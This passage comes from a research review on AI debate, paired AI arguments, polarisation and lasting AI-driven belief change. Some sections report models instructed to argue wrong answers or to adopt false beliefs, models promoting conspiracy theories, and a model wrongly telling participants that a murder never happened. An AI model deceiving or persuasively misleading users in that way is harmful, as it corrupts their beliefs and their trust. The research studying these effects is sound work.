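Participants in two other conditions read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group, so including them gives a better estimate. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of roughly 324 readers rose from about 48% before the debate to about 59% after it. Carro and colleagues do not report this combined figure. Guessing is unlikely to explain accuracy that high, and the gain of about ten points is close to the 7 points in the COVID-19 debates. A gain of 7 to 10 points seems a fair summary of both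 experiments.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Suppose a participant reads a debate about US policy in the 1970s. One side says that the government limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other says that it only supported exploratory research. The next question is whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who has just learned that supersonic aircraft were in commercial use should find this question easier.

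In this condition, 58.4% picked the true statement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so participants may have been guessing. The researchers argue that the benefit transfers because 58.4% is almost identical to the 57.6% for people who answered the question that was debated. With so few people, the real difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Nobody yet knows whether a debate about one claim helps people judge the next one, which is a problem for a public tool because it can't stage a debate on every version of a false belief.

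The best results came from pooling judges' votes. When the researchers put judges into small groups and took the majority view, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

Pooling works here because each reader is right more often than not. If three readers are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 66% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, pooling lowers accuracy to 35%. Pooled votes suit the original purpose of debate, which was to give the developer of an AI system one good verdict. They do less for a member of the public, whose own belief is no more accurate because a group of strangers reached the right answer. A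 website could publish the pooled verdict, but readers could have got an answer directly from a model.

Confident readers were somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all readers in the same sample.

### What if the single adviser is usually right?

A chatbot is usually wrong much less often than a consultant. A reader choosing between a chatbot and a debate needs to know how accurate a single adviser must be before it is a better choice than a debate.

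Rahman and colleagues do not answer this, but their results allow a rough calculation. They report how judges did when the consultant was arguing for the right answer and when it was arguing for the wrong one. Judges finished with the right answer in 183 of 218 sessions with a right consultant (83.9%) and in 86 of 230 sessions with a wrong one (37.4%). If an adviser is right with probability *p*, and readers respond to it as these judges did, then

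reader accuracy = 0.839*p* + 0.374(1 − *p*)

Accuracy after debate was 70.1%. Setting the two equal gives

*p* = (0.701 − 0.374) / (0.839 − 0.374) ≈ 0.70

So a single adviser beats debate once it is right more than about 70% of the time.

| How often the adviser is right | Reader accuracy with the adviser | Reader accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 77% | 70% |
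| 93% | 81% | 70% |

Readers who consult a good adviser are less accurate than the adviser itself. If the adviser is right 93% of the time, readers are right only 81% of the time, because they reject some of its correct answers. They would do better to believe it, but they have no easy way of knowing that.

Ordinary sampling error alone puts the 70% figure between about 58% and 83%, and the true range is wider because the same judges appear repeatedly. The figure was about 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics. If sceptics need to hear both sides, one might expect the reverse. But these sceptics resisted wrong consultants fairly well and listened to right ones nearly as much as mainstream judges did, so they had less to gain from hearing the opposing side. The groups are small, however, and these sceptics had agreed to spend several sessions talking to an AI about COVID-19.

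For each percentage point by which debate leads consultancy, a single adviser has to be right about two percentage points more often for consultancy to match debate. Debate led by 4 points on the climate claims, so an adviser there would have to be right about 59% of the time, if those judges responded to a single adviser in the same way.

A correct consultant seems even more helpful when the aim is to correct false beliefs. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 45% in debate. In a debate, the judge hears the same good case but also hears an opponent argue against it.

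The calculation assumes that people would treat an ordinary assistant as these judges treated the consultant, and they may not. The consultant was told to put winning first, whereas an ordinary assistant might admit doubt, which should make its mistakes less convincing. On the other hand, judges had to comment on the consultant's case in every round, and people rarely examine a chatbot's answer so closely. Users who just believe the assistant will be as accurate as the assistant, which is better than debate whenever the assistant is right more than 70% of the time, so the break-even point hardly changes.

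### How often are chatbots right?

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they tested AI models as well as people on their pairs of statements. Before seeing any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 picked the true statement about 85% of the time, GPT-4o 86%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. People who read debates on the same material picked it about 59% of the time. Participants would have done far better by asking any of these models and believing the answer than by reading a debate between two copies of a stronger model.

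These questions may have suited the models because they concern established facts that were probably in the training data and were posed as a neutral choice between two statements. The COVID-19 claims seem to have been harder. When Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates about them, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges. They don't report its accuracy without a debate. If that was similar, GPT-4o as a plain assistant would have been near the break-even point, and its users would have had little reason to prefer either format.

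False stories in the news can be harder still. If a rumour started this morning, a chatbot's training data cannot contain a rebuttal, and a web search may turn up mostly pages that repeat it. The chatbot's accuracy on such claims could easily fall below 70%, but debaters built from the same model would have the same gaps in knowledge. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate is therefore the best choice only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the model knows more than the reader but not so much that the reader should just ask it.

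Good sources might widen that range. The debaters on COVID-19 could cite web pages, so the one defending the right answer had real evidence even if GPT-4o alone would have answered wrongly. But a developer could give the same pages to a plain assistant, which would probably improve its answers too.

A model's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Carro and colleagues told some models to adopt a false general belief about the topic, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement only 13% of the time before the debate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%. This is closer to role-play than to a mistake, but users couldn't tell that without seeing the instructions. By the formula above, readers advised by a model that is right 13% of the time would judge correctly 43% of the time, far below the 70% they reached after debate.

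The best case for debate on accuracy grounds is probably that an opposing voice makes readers much more accurate when the adviser is bad and only somewhat less accurate when it is good. Among judges who started out right, half gave up their answer when a consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 15% in debates. Someone who thinks their chatbot might be dishonest or controlled by an interested party has reason to want that protection. But the protection requires an opponent that isn't instructed by the same company or government. Neither experiment tested this, since both had a single model argue both sides.

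### What if most readers are already right?

A debate shows every reader an argument for the wrong answer, including readers who already believed the right one. Whether it raises average accuracy therefore depends on how many readers were right beforehand.

Mainstream judges in the COVID-19 debates show how the balance works. They began with the wrong answer in 83 sessions and corrected it in 36 of them, or 43%. They began with the right answer in 149 sessions and lost it in 20, or 13%. Suppose that these two rates hold for any audience, which is an assumption made here and not one that Rahman and colleagues make. If a share *a* of readers are right beforehand, then

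share right afterwards = 0.866*a* + 0.434(1 − *a*)

The two shares are equal when *a* is about 76%. Below that, debate raises average accuracy, and above it, debate lowers it.

| Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 64% | 71% |
| 76% | 76% |
| 90% | 82% |

If 90% of readers already judge a claim correctly, showing a debate about it to 1,000 people would correct about 43 of them and mislead about 121. Many familiar false claims are like this, with only a small minority believing them. A website could show the debate only to people who hold the false belief, but its designers would first have to decide which belief is false, and they could then correct it more directly with a single adviser.

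There are good reasons to doubt that the rates would stay constant. They come from only 56 changed answers, and sampling error alone puts the break-even point anywhere from about 67% to 84%. The claims were also unusual because the researchers chose ones whose wrong answers would sound plausible even after careful thought, which gave the false side plenty to say. The false side may have much less to say about a claim that 90% of people get right. Costello and colleagues' experiments showed that an AI free to invent evidence can still find plenty to say, but their participants started out unsure, unlike most readers of a familiar false claim.

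Guessing is a deeper problem for the calculation. On a true-or-false question, about half of those who guess will be right. If all 83 wrong answers were guesses, then about 83 of the 149 right answers were probably guesses too, and perhaps only the guessers changed their minds. In that case, debate would never mislead anyone who knew the answer. It would help less as more people knew the answer, but it would never lower average accuracy. This seems too optimistic, because 13% of all judges who were right and at least 70% confident switched to the wrong answer after a debate. Some of them may also have been guessing, despite their confidence.

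Some people may also change their answers for no particular reason. In the consultancy sessions, 14 of 135 judges abandoned a right answer that the consultant had agreed with. Neither experiment had a group who answered twice without reading any arguments, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the reversals that look like harm from debate, and some of the corrections.

Among the AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, high accuracy before the debate did not determine accuracy after it. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. People may vary as much as these models do. The 76% figure is therefore most safely read as a reason to measure what an audience believes before a debate and to count how many people change their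 minds afterwards.

### Would ordinary readers do as well?

Both experiments paid their judges, but ordinary readers are unpaid. Sessions in the COVID-19 debates took 11 minutes. At that rate, 100 people would spend about 18 hours in total to produce seven more right answers, or more than two and a half hours for each one. A plain answer takes seconds to read. Even if debate and a chatbot were equally accurate, most people would have little reason to choose the debate, and those who did would probably be unusually patient or interested in the topic.

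The experiments also let people choose between only two answers, but many disputed claims are partly true, or true only under some conditions. For example, whether a cloth mask works less well than a surgical one depends on the cloth and the fit. A judge who learned this from a debate would still have had to mark the claim true or false. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements without having experts in each field check them, so a few answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

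The COVID-19 debate results all come from 51 people in the United States. Carro and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, and had fewer than 100 people in the condition behind their main result. Debate helped in both experiments, but neither was large enough to show how much it helps any particular kind of reader.

Both experiments used three rounds of debate. The evidence is weaker for paired AI arguments without replies, which are cheaper to produce and quicker to read. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Si and colleagues found that people who saw ChatGPT's paragraphs both for and against a claim were less likely to follow the model when it was wrong, but were not significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine.

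## Does reading both sides moderate people's views or harden them?

Reading civil arguments for both sides seldom hardens people's views, but it doesn't reliably bring opposing camps closer together. In most experiments, both camps keep roughly the same views or move a similar distance in the same direction, so they still disagree about as much as before.

### The death-penalty experiment

The fear that reading both sides hardens people's views comes largely from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), a study of 48 Stanford undergraduates. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The researchers gave all of them the same two invented reports, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The students read each result, then a description of the method along with criticisms of it.

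Each camp rated the report that agreed with it as better conducted and more convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept evidence for their own view at face value and search opposing evidence for faults. After reading both reports, the students rated how much their views had changed on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points against it.

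Biased assimilation is a threat to paired arguments because it can drive people apart even if everyone responds to each argument in the right direction. Suppose one reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 20% likely. They read two equally good cases. Each reader treats the friendly case as 3-to-1 evidence and the unfriendly one as only 1.5-to-1 evidence. The first reader's odds change from 4 to

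4 × 3 / 1.5 = 8

which is a probability of 89%. By the same arithmetic, the second reader drops to 11%. Yet either case alone would have moved both readers the way its author intended.

### Later tests

The 1979 experiment had two weaknesses. It relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed, and it had no comparison group, since everyone read the same mixed evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in the changes people reported. But researchers who measured opinions before and after people read the evidence have generally not found it.

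Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, showed that the result depends on the method. When they repeated the original procedure with 118 people recruited online, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved towards it and opponents said they had moved against it, as in the original study. But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read two reports on the same side, or reports with no clear finding. People who read two reports that the death penalty reduces crime believed in deterrence more than people who read two reports of the opposite, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents. Perhaps people who are asked how much their views have changed answer by saying which side they are on.

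Guess and Coppock also tested evidence about gun control on 2,122 Americans, shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence that gun laws don't work reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. In 23 of 24 estimates across their three experiments, views moved in the direction of the information. They found no sign of backlash, in which people move away from the evidence they are shown.

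A lack of backlash doesn't show whether paired arguments moderate or harden views, because neither reader in the example above showed any. The better test is whether supporters and opponents move further apart after reading one case for and one against. Two of the experiments allow this comparison. In the death-penalty experiment, the reports with no clear finding serve as neutral material. In the other, 1,169 people watched two videos in favour of raising the minimum wage, two against, one of each, or neutral ones about state wage rules. The table uses the published estimates to compare the opinions of people who got one item from each side with those of people who got neutral material.

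| Question | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | +$0.49 | +$0.60 |
| Support for raising the minimum wage (1–7) | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| Support for the death penalty (1–7) | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.30 |

No row has positive numbers for supporters and negative numbers for opponents, as it would if seeing both sides hardened people's views. The gap between the camps widened slightly in the second and third rows and narrowed slightly in the other two, and chance could explain all four changes. But only 93 people watched the neutral videos and 112 read two inconclusive reports, so a modest widening could have gone unnoticed.

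One result gives some support to the fear that seeing both sides hardens people's views. After one of the four pairings of opposed videos, support for a higher minimum wage was more spread out than after the neutral videos (a standard deviation of 2.09 points, compared with 1.64). Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen without any backlash, if the videos moved some people further than others.

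Opinions can also spread out because undecided people make up their minds. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish these people from those who move from a moderate view to an extreme one, which they found did happen after mixed evidence, but infrequently. Helping undecided readers form a view is part of the purpose of a tool that presents both sides, even if the tool looks harmful when judged by the spread of opinions.

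### Arguments about what people care about most

Defenders of the hardening theory could reply that few people feel strongly about the minimum wage. Velez and Liu (2024) addressed this in *Confronting Core Issues* by asking each participant to name an issue they cared deeply about and state their position. GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that position. In the first experiment, which had usable data from 1,782 participants, some people read four supportive arguments, some read four opposing ones, and some read two of each. The last group read something close to paired AI arguments, though each was only a sentence long.

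Reading mixed arguments didn't detectably harden participants' positions. Among participants told not to worry about accuracy, those who read both sides ended slightly less certain than those who read only supportive arguments, by 0.88 points on a 101-point scale. Participants still showed signs of biased assimilation. About 25% of their responses to arguments were dismissive when all the arguments opposed their view, compared with 9% when all supported it. People can evidently dismiss an argument without becoming more convinced of their own view.

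This test could hardly detect hardening, because 71% of participants had already chosen the maximum certainty before they read anything. Velez and Liu later used scales that left more room for views to strengthen, and a civil opposing argument still didn't harden them. Views did harden when the AI attacked people's positions with vitriol. This is fairly encouraging for paired AI arguments, since a developer can tell both models to be civil, whereas a website that quotes human partisans has to include their insults or edit them out.

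### When opposed arguments cancel out

Political scientists have studied a similar problem called competitive framing. A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. For example, a newspaper can present an extremist group's march as a matter of free speech or public safety, and its choice may affect whether readers would allow the march. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, and later Dennis Chong and James Druckman, studied how people respond to seeing opposing frames together. The frames tended to cancel out, and people went back to the position that fitted their own values.

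The minimum-wage experiment showed a similar offsetting effect. People who watched two videos against an increase wanted a minimum wage of $8.67 on average, and people who watched two in favour wanted $10.93. Those who watched one of each wanted about $9.63 on average, close to the midpoint. This was somewhat more than the $9.23 people wanted after the neutral videos, possibly because some of the persuasive videos mentioned specific higher wages.

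On a question of values, it is good if the effects of the two arguments cancel out. Whether a city should allow the march depends partly on how much its residents value free speech and public safety, and their answer shouldn't depend on which newspaper they read. Paired arguments could protect people from one-sided persuasion on such questions without telling them what to think.

But if someone has a false belief about a fact, they keep it when the two arguments cancel out. A reader who wrongly thinks that cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones reads a good case for each side and then returns to that belief. In terms of the truth advantage, this is a 1-to-1 debate. To correct the reader, the true case has to be noticeably stronger, so that the two don't cancel out.

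### Balanced chatbots and opposing ones

If balanced arguments partly cancel each other out, a chatbot that gives both sides should change fewer minds than one that argues against the user. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of chatbot in a study of 83 students, who discussed whether economic growth can help environmental protection. A GPT-3.5 chatbot responded to each point a student made by arguing both sides, objecting, or agreeing.

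| Chatbot | Students who changed their opinion | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave both sides | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Always disagreed | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Always agreed | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |

The difference between the balanced and the disagreeing chatbots was barely statistically significant. Of the students whose chatbot always agreed with them, 33% changed their opinion, even though it gave them no reason to. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. The study had no group that answered twice without talking to a chatbot, so the 31% who changed their opinion after hearing both sides may only reflect how often people give a different answer the second time.

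The question also had no right answer, so a change of opinion wasn't a correction. Still, the study suggests a trade-off between corrective dialogue and paired arguments. The chatbot that always disagreed changed more minds, but students trusted it less than the one that gave both sides. Part of the distrust came from its design, which made it switch sides whenever students began to agree with it. One student called it unreliable for this reason. Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots, each with a fixed position.

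Shi and colleagues took a similar approach in 2024, using debates among several AI personas to try to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Several personas could show readers that people on the same side hold their view for different reasons, which a pair of opposed cases tends to hide. But readers would have more to read, and if one model writes all the personas, adding another may not add a new argument.

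de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, doubt that an AI makes a good opponent at all, since it has no beliefs or stakes of its own and people may defer to it too readily. They build on a theory that people reason in order to defend their views to others, and that groups do well because members check one another's arguments. On this theory, confirmation bias is useful in a group whose members disagree, because each person does the work of finding the best case for one side. de Jong and colleagues would therefore have people form a view alone, use AI to sharpen it and hear likely objections, and then discuss it with other people. Someone reading paired arguments alone has no such group. If the cases don't reply to each other, the reader has to find the faults in the friendly case unaided, which is where biased assimilation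 predicts they will do worst.

### A benchmark from human deliberation

Deliberative polls are a much more demanding way of showing people both sides. A random sample of citizens answers a set of policy questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same way. They took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting and AI chatbots. Then 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most participants discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone.

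Support for the proposals tended to shift in the same direction after the conversations as it had in the polls. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues take the similarity to the polls as a sign that the models' influence is broadly healthy, because people with different politics can accept deliberation as a fair process even when they disagree about what the outcome should be.

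But the chatbots didn't bring people together as deliberation had. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points larger, a change that could easily be due to chance. The spread of opinions had also fallen in the polls, but it grew slightly after the conversations. That growth wasn't clearly different from the change in the travel group.

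The study didn't test paired arguments, because its models were ordinary conversation partners. But it does raise the question of which part of a deliberative poll brings people together. Paired AI arguments could provide something like the briefing material and perhaps the competing experts, but not the other citizens. If people's views move closer because they meet their opponents, improving the written arguments won't have that effect.

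### Feelings towards opponents

People can also become kinder to their opponents without changing their own opinions. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot played a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Affective polarisation fell by about 11% when a chatbot from the other party agreed with participants, mainly because they felt warmer towards that party. Participants also saw the two parties as closer together on the issue. But their own positions didn't change, and nearly all these effects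 had gone a month later.

When a chatbot from participants' own party disagreed with them, their affective polarisation fell by about 7%, mainly because they felt cooler towards that party. A lower polarisation score can therefore mean that people like their own side less, without liking their opponents any more.

People can also change their opinions without gaining much respect for their opponents. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) showed people GPT-4 arguments against their views on immigration or on teaching in schools. Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and a single generic message did about as well as a six-turn conversation, which is encouraging for a format that people only read. But participants mostly didn't come to see their opponents as more reasonable or more worthy of respect, except in interactive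 conversations about schools, where the AI often argued for tolerance.

Readers might gain more from arguing than from reading. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, most of them with an AI on the other side and some in an essay. In the short run, defending one's own view against the AI reduced affective polarisation more than arguing the other side did. It also moved people further towards the opposing position, presumably because the AI was then supplying the arguments they disagreed with. For people defending their own view, an adversarial debate was no worse than a friendly discussion. These results contrast with a common teaching practice, in which students argue against their own view in the hope of opening their minds.

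Zhu and colleagues found that people who argued against their own view with an AI showed less understanding of the other side immediately afterwards than people who did so in an essay. The two essay groups had only 58 people combined, so the comparisons with essays are uncertain. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) reported better results from arguing the other side. Its participants tried to argue like authentic believers in the opposing view, which reduced animosity and shifted their own stance in the short term, whether they wrote or debated.

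A fall in affective polarisation doesn't guarantee stronger support for democratic norms. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, people who defended their own view against an AI felt better about their opponents but ended with lower support for democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay.

### More accurate, less extreme or kinder

For a tool meant to correct false beliefs, accuracy matters most, and moderation can be a poor guide to it. A reader whose confidence in a true claim hardens from 70% to 95% has become more accurate, and moderating to 75% would undo most of that gain. Most of the experiments on polarisation used policy questions with no agreed answer, where moderation was natural to measure. If researchers used the same measure for a claim about masks, they would count it as a success when a well-informed reader became less sure.

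In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but greater accuracy doesn't necessarily bring opposing camps closer together. Alexander Coppock, one of the researchers behind the backlash experiments, explains in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue just talk data* that both camps can move in parallel. For example, evidence that free school lunches reduce dropout rates can make both supporters and opponents like the policy more, although they will still disagree about it.

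Kindness toward opponents may even conflict with accuracy. Readers may come to respect their opponents because they learned that those opponents have reasons, which is a gain, or because two equal columns led them to think that experts are evenly split. A questionnaire about warmth and respect could give the same result in both cases, so researchers studying paired arguments would need to ask the same readers about the claim, their opponents and what they think experts believe. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

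## How long does AI-driven belief change last, and does it need an opposing side?

A conversation in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory can lower belief in it for at least two months, without a second AI to defend the theory. Effects on other topics have usually faded faster. No published experiment seems to have followed up with people who read paired AI arguments, so nobody knows how long the effects of those arguments last.

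### Two months later

Most later work builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In its two experiments, with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo lowered their belief by about a fifth. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy needs such as a sense of control or certainty, and that evidence could therefore do little to change them.

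Participants rated a one-sentence summary of their own theory before and after a three-round conversation in which the AI argued against it, a procedure *Just the Facts* later copied. The researchers kept only people whose first rating was at least 50 out of 100. A control group, 40% of participants, talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. In the first experiment only, the researchers invited people back after ten days and again after two months to rate the same sentence.

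Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the treatment group ended with belief below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true.

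Of the 774 people in the first experiment, 529 answered the two-month survey. Their average belief had changed by 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31), so the effect probably faded little, if at all.

In 2026, *Science*, which published the study, warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. Their September 2026 update to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* lowers the number of believers with complete data to 2,044, but the reported effect is still about 20% and still lasts two months.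 The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The follow-up surveys may themselves have helped the correction last, because answering a question about a belief can remind people why they changed it. Someone who reads a web page once gets no such reminder. Maertens and colleagues found a similar benefit from repeated testing in 2021, using a game that teaches players to recognise misinformation. The game's effect lasted about three months when they tested players regularly, but faded within two months when they didn't.

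### What makes the correction work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. The table shows how far belief fell in their two experiments, which had 2,193 participants in total.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, GPT-4** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Presented as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
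| AI's persuasive aim disclosed beforehand | 9.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2, GPT-5.2** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, the only change that clearly weakened the effect was withholding facts and arguments. The AI then used stories and emotional appeals instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, a pooled analysis of about 28,000 people similarly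 found that checking specific claims, dates and quotations tends to work better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism.

In the version presented as a debate, the participant was the AI's only opponent, so it did not test debate between AIs. Still, a corrective dialogue is not entirely one-sided, because the believer has already written out the case for the theory and can keep defending it. Paired arguments replace the believer's case with one written by an AI, which may be much more persuasive. In another study, Costello and colleagues showed that models can promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as they rebut them.

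The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard dialogue's effect. Calling the exchange a debate might therefore have reduced the effect by a few points without the experiment detecting it. The single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, but the true share could be from 58% to about 100%.

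With that caveat, the results are encouraging for a format that people only read. They also weaken one reason for using paired arguments, the concern that distrustful readers will reject an AI that sets out to correct them. Telling people about the AI's aim didn't detectably reduce its effect. Across three experiments, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group did. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human.

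However, these participants had agreed to take a paid survey. Even so, 5% of those assigned to the standard dialogue in the second experiment dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with less than 1% of those assigned to the single message. Website visitors can leave at the first sentence they dislike, and a page that includes their own side might keep them reading longer.

*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, measured belief only at the end of each session, so it shows what changes people's minds at first, which may differ from what has a lasting effect. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued about legal kidney markets and free trade using consequences, moral rules, emotions or stories. All four kinds of argument shifted attitudes at first, and most of the shifts were still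 there a week later. At the later follow-ups, which ran to 18 weeks, only the effects of stories remained. The thesis measured attitudes to policies rather than beliefs about facts, but its result suggests that the arguments that work best at first may not work best two months later.

### Conspiracy theories about breaking news

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI arguments against conspiracy theories too new to have the rebuttals that build up around decades-old ones. They ran one experiment within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another about a week after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The models' training data predated both events, so the researchers gave the models a summary of the confirmed facts, rumours investigators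 had already disproved, and open questions.

This didn't prevent every mistake. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly told the participant that nobody had murdered Kirk. The main analysis includes the seven of these conversations that involved conspiracy believers.

In the Trump experiment (472 believers), the dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points more than an unrelated conversation did. In the Kirk experiment (1,042 believers), the difference was 7.5 points. These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study. In the Trump experiment, where little was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts than it had with older theories and more often stressed how much was still uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt both a specific plot and the official account, and trust in the official account did not clearly rise.

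A third group in each experiment read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event. Their belief fell only about one point more than it did among people who had talked about cats and dogs. This is a concern for the use of paired arguments, which usually address a general audience rather than a particular reader's reasons. The single message in *Just the Facts* did far better, but the AI had written it in response to each person's evidence. The comparison is rough, because a list of facts isn't an argument and the theories were different. Argyle and colleagues found that a generic political message worked about as well as a conversation, so tailoring may matter more for conspiracy theories than for policy opinions.

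Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, police caught a second gunman, and the researchers asked 270 of the original believers about him in a follow-up survey. The odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high among people who had been through the corrective dialogue as among the other participants.

The preregistered Kirk follow-up had weaker results. About a month after the dialogues, 872 believers answered questions about a mass shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Those who had had the corrective dialogue scored only 0.5 points lower than the others on belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting (95% confidence interval: 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics, but this difference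 was barely statistically significant.

### A belief that stays changed, and an effect that spreads

Belief change persists if someone still rejects the claim they heard arguments about, and it spreads if they also become more sceptical of claims nobody discussed with them. The 2024 study measured both, while the follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments measured only spread. A null result about the church shooting doesn't show that people went back to their old beliefs about Kirk, because the follow-up didn't ask about those beliefs.

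The 2024 study found that the effect spread somewhat to other conspiracy theories. The treatment group's average belief in 15 common conspiracy theories was 2.5 points lower at two months than before the conversation. For theories that participants had believed at the start, the treatment group's belief was 5.3 points lower than the control group's. These effects are much smaller than the effect on the theory discussed, which is unsurprising because evidence about the moon landing has little bearing on who killed President Kennedy.

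In the Kirk experiment, the researchers also compared individual participants and estimated that 12% of a person's immediate change in belief about Kirk was still visible in their beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% in their general conspiracy beliefs. These figures are only suggestive, and the researchers don't treat them as proof of an effect. Someone who becomes less suspicious during one conversation may have been growing less suspicious anyway.

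A public tool's effects on belief must last. It would help if they also spread to other beliefs, but a reader who learns to distrust conspiracy theories in general may dismiss the next one even if it is true. About 1% of participants in the 2024 study had named a theory that was clearly true, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The AI didn't detectably lower their belief, but there were too few of them to conclude much from this.

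### How much is left on other subjects?

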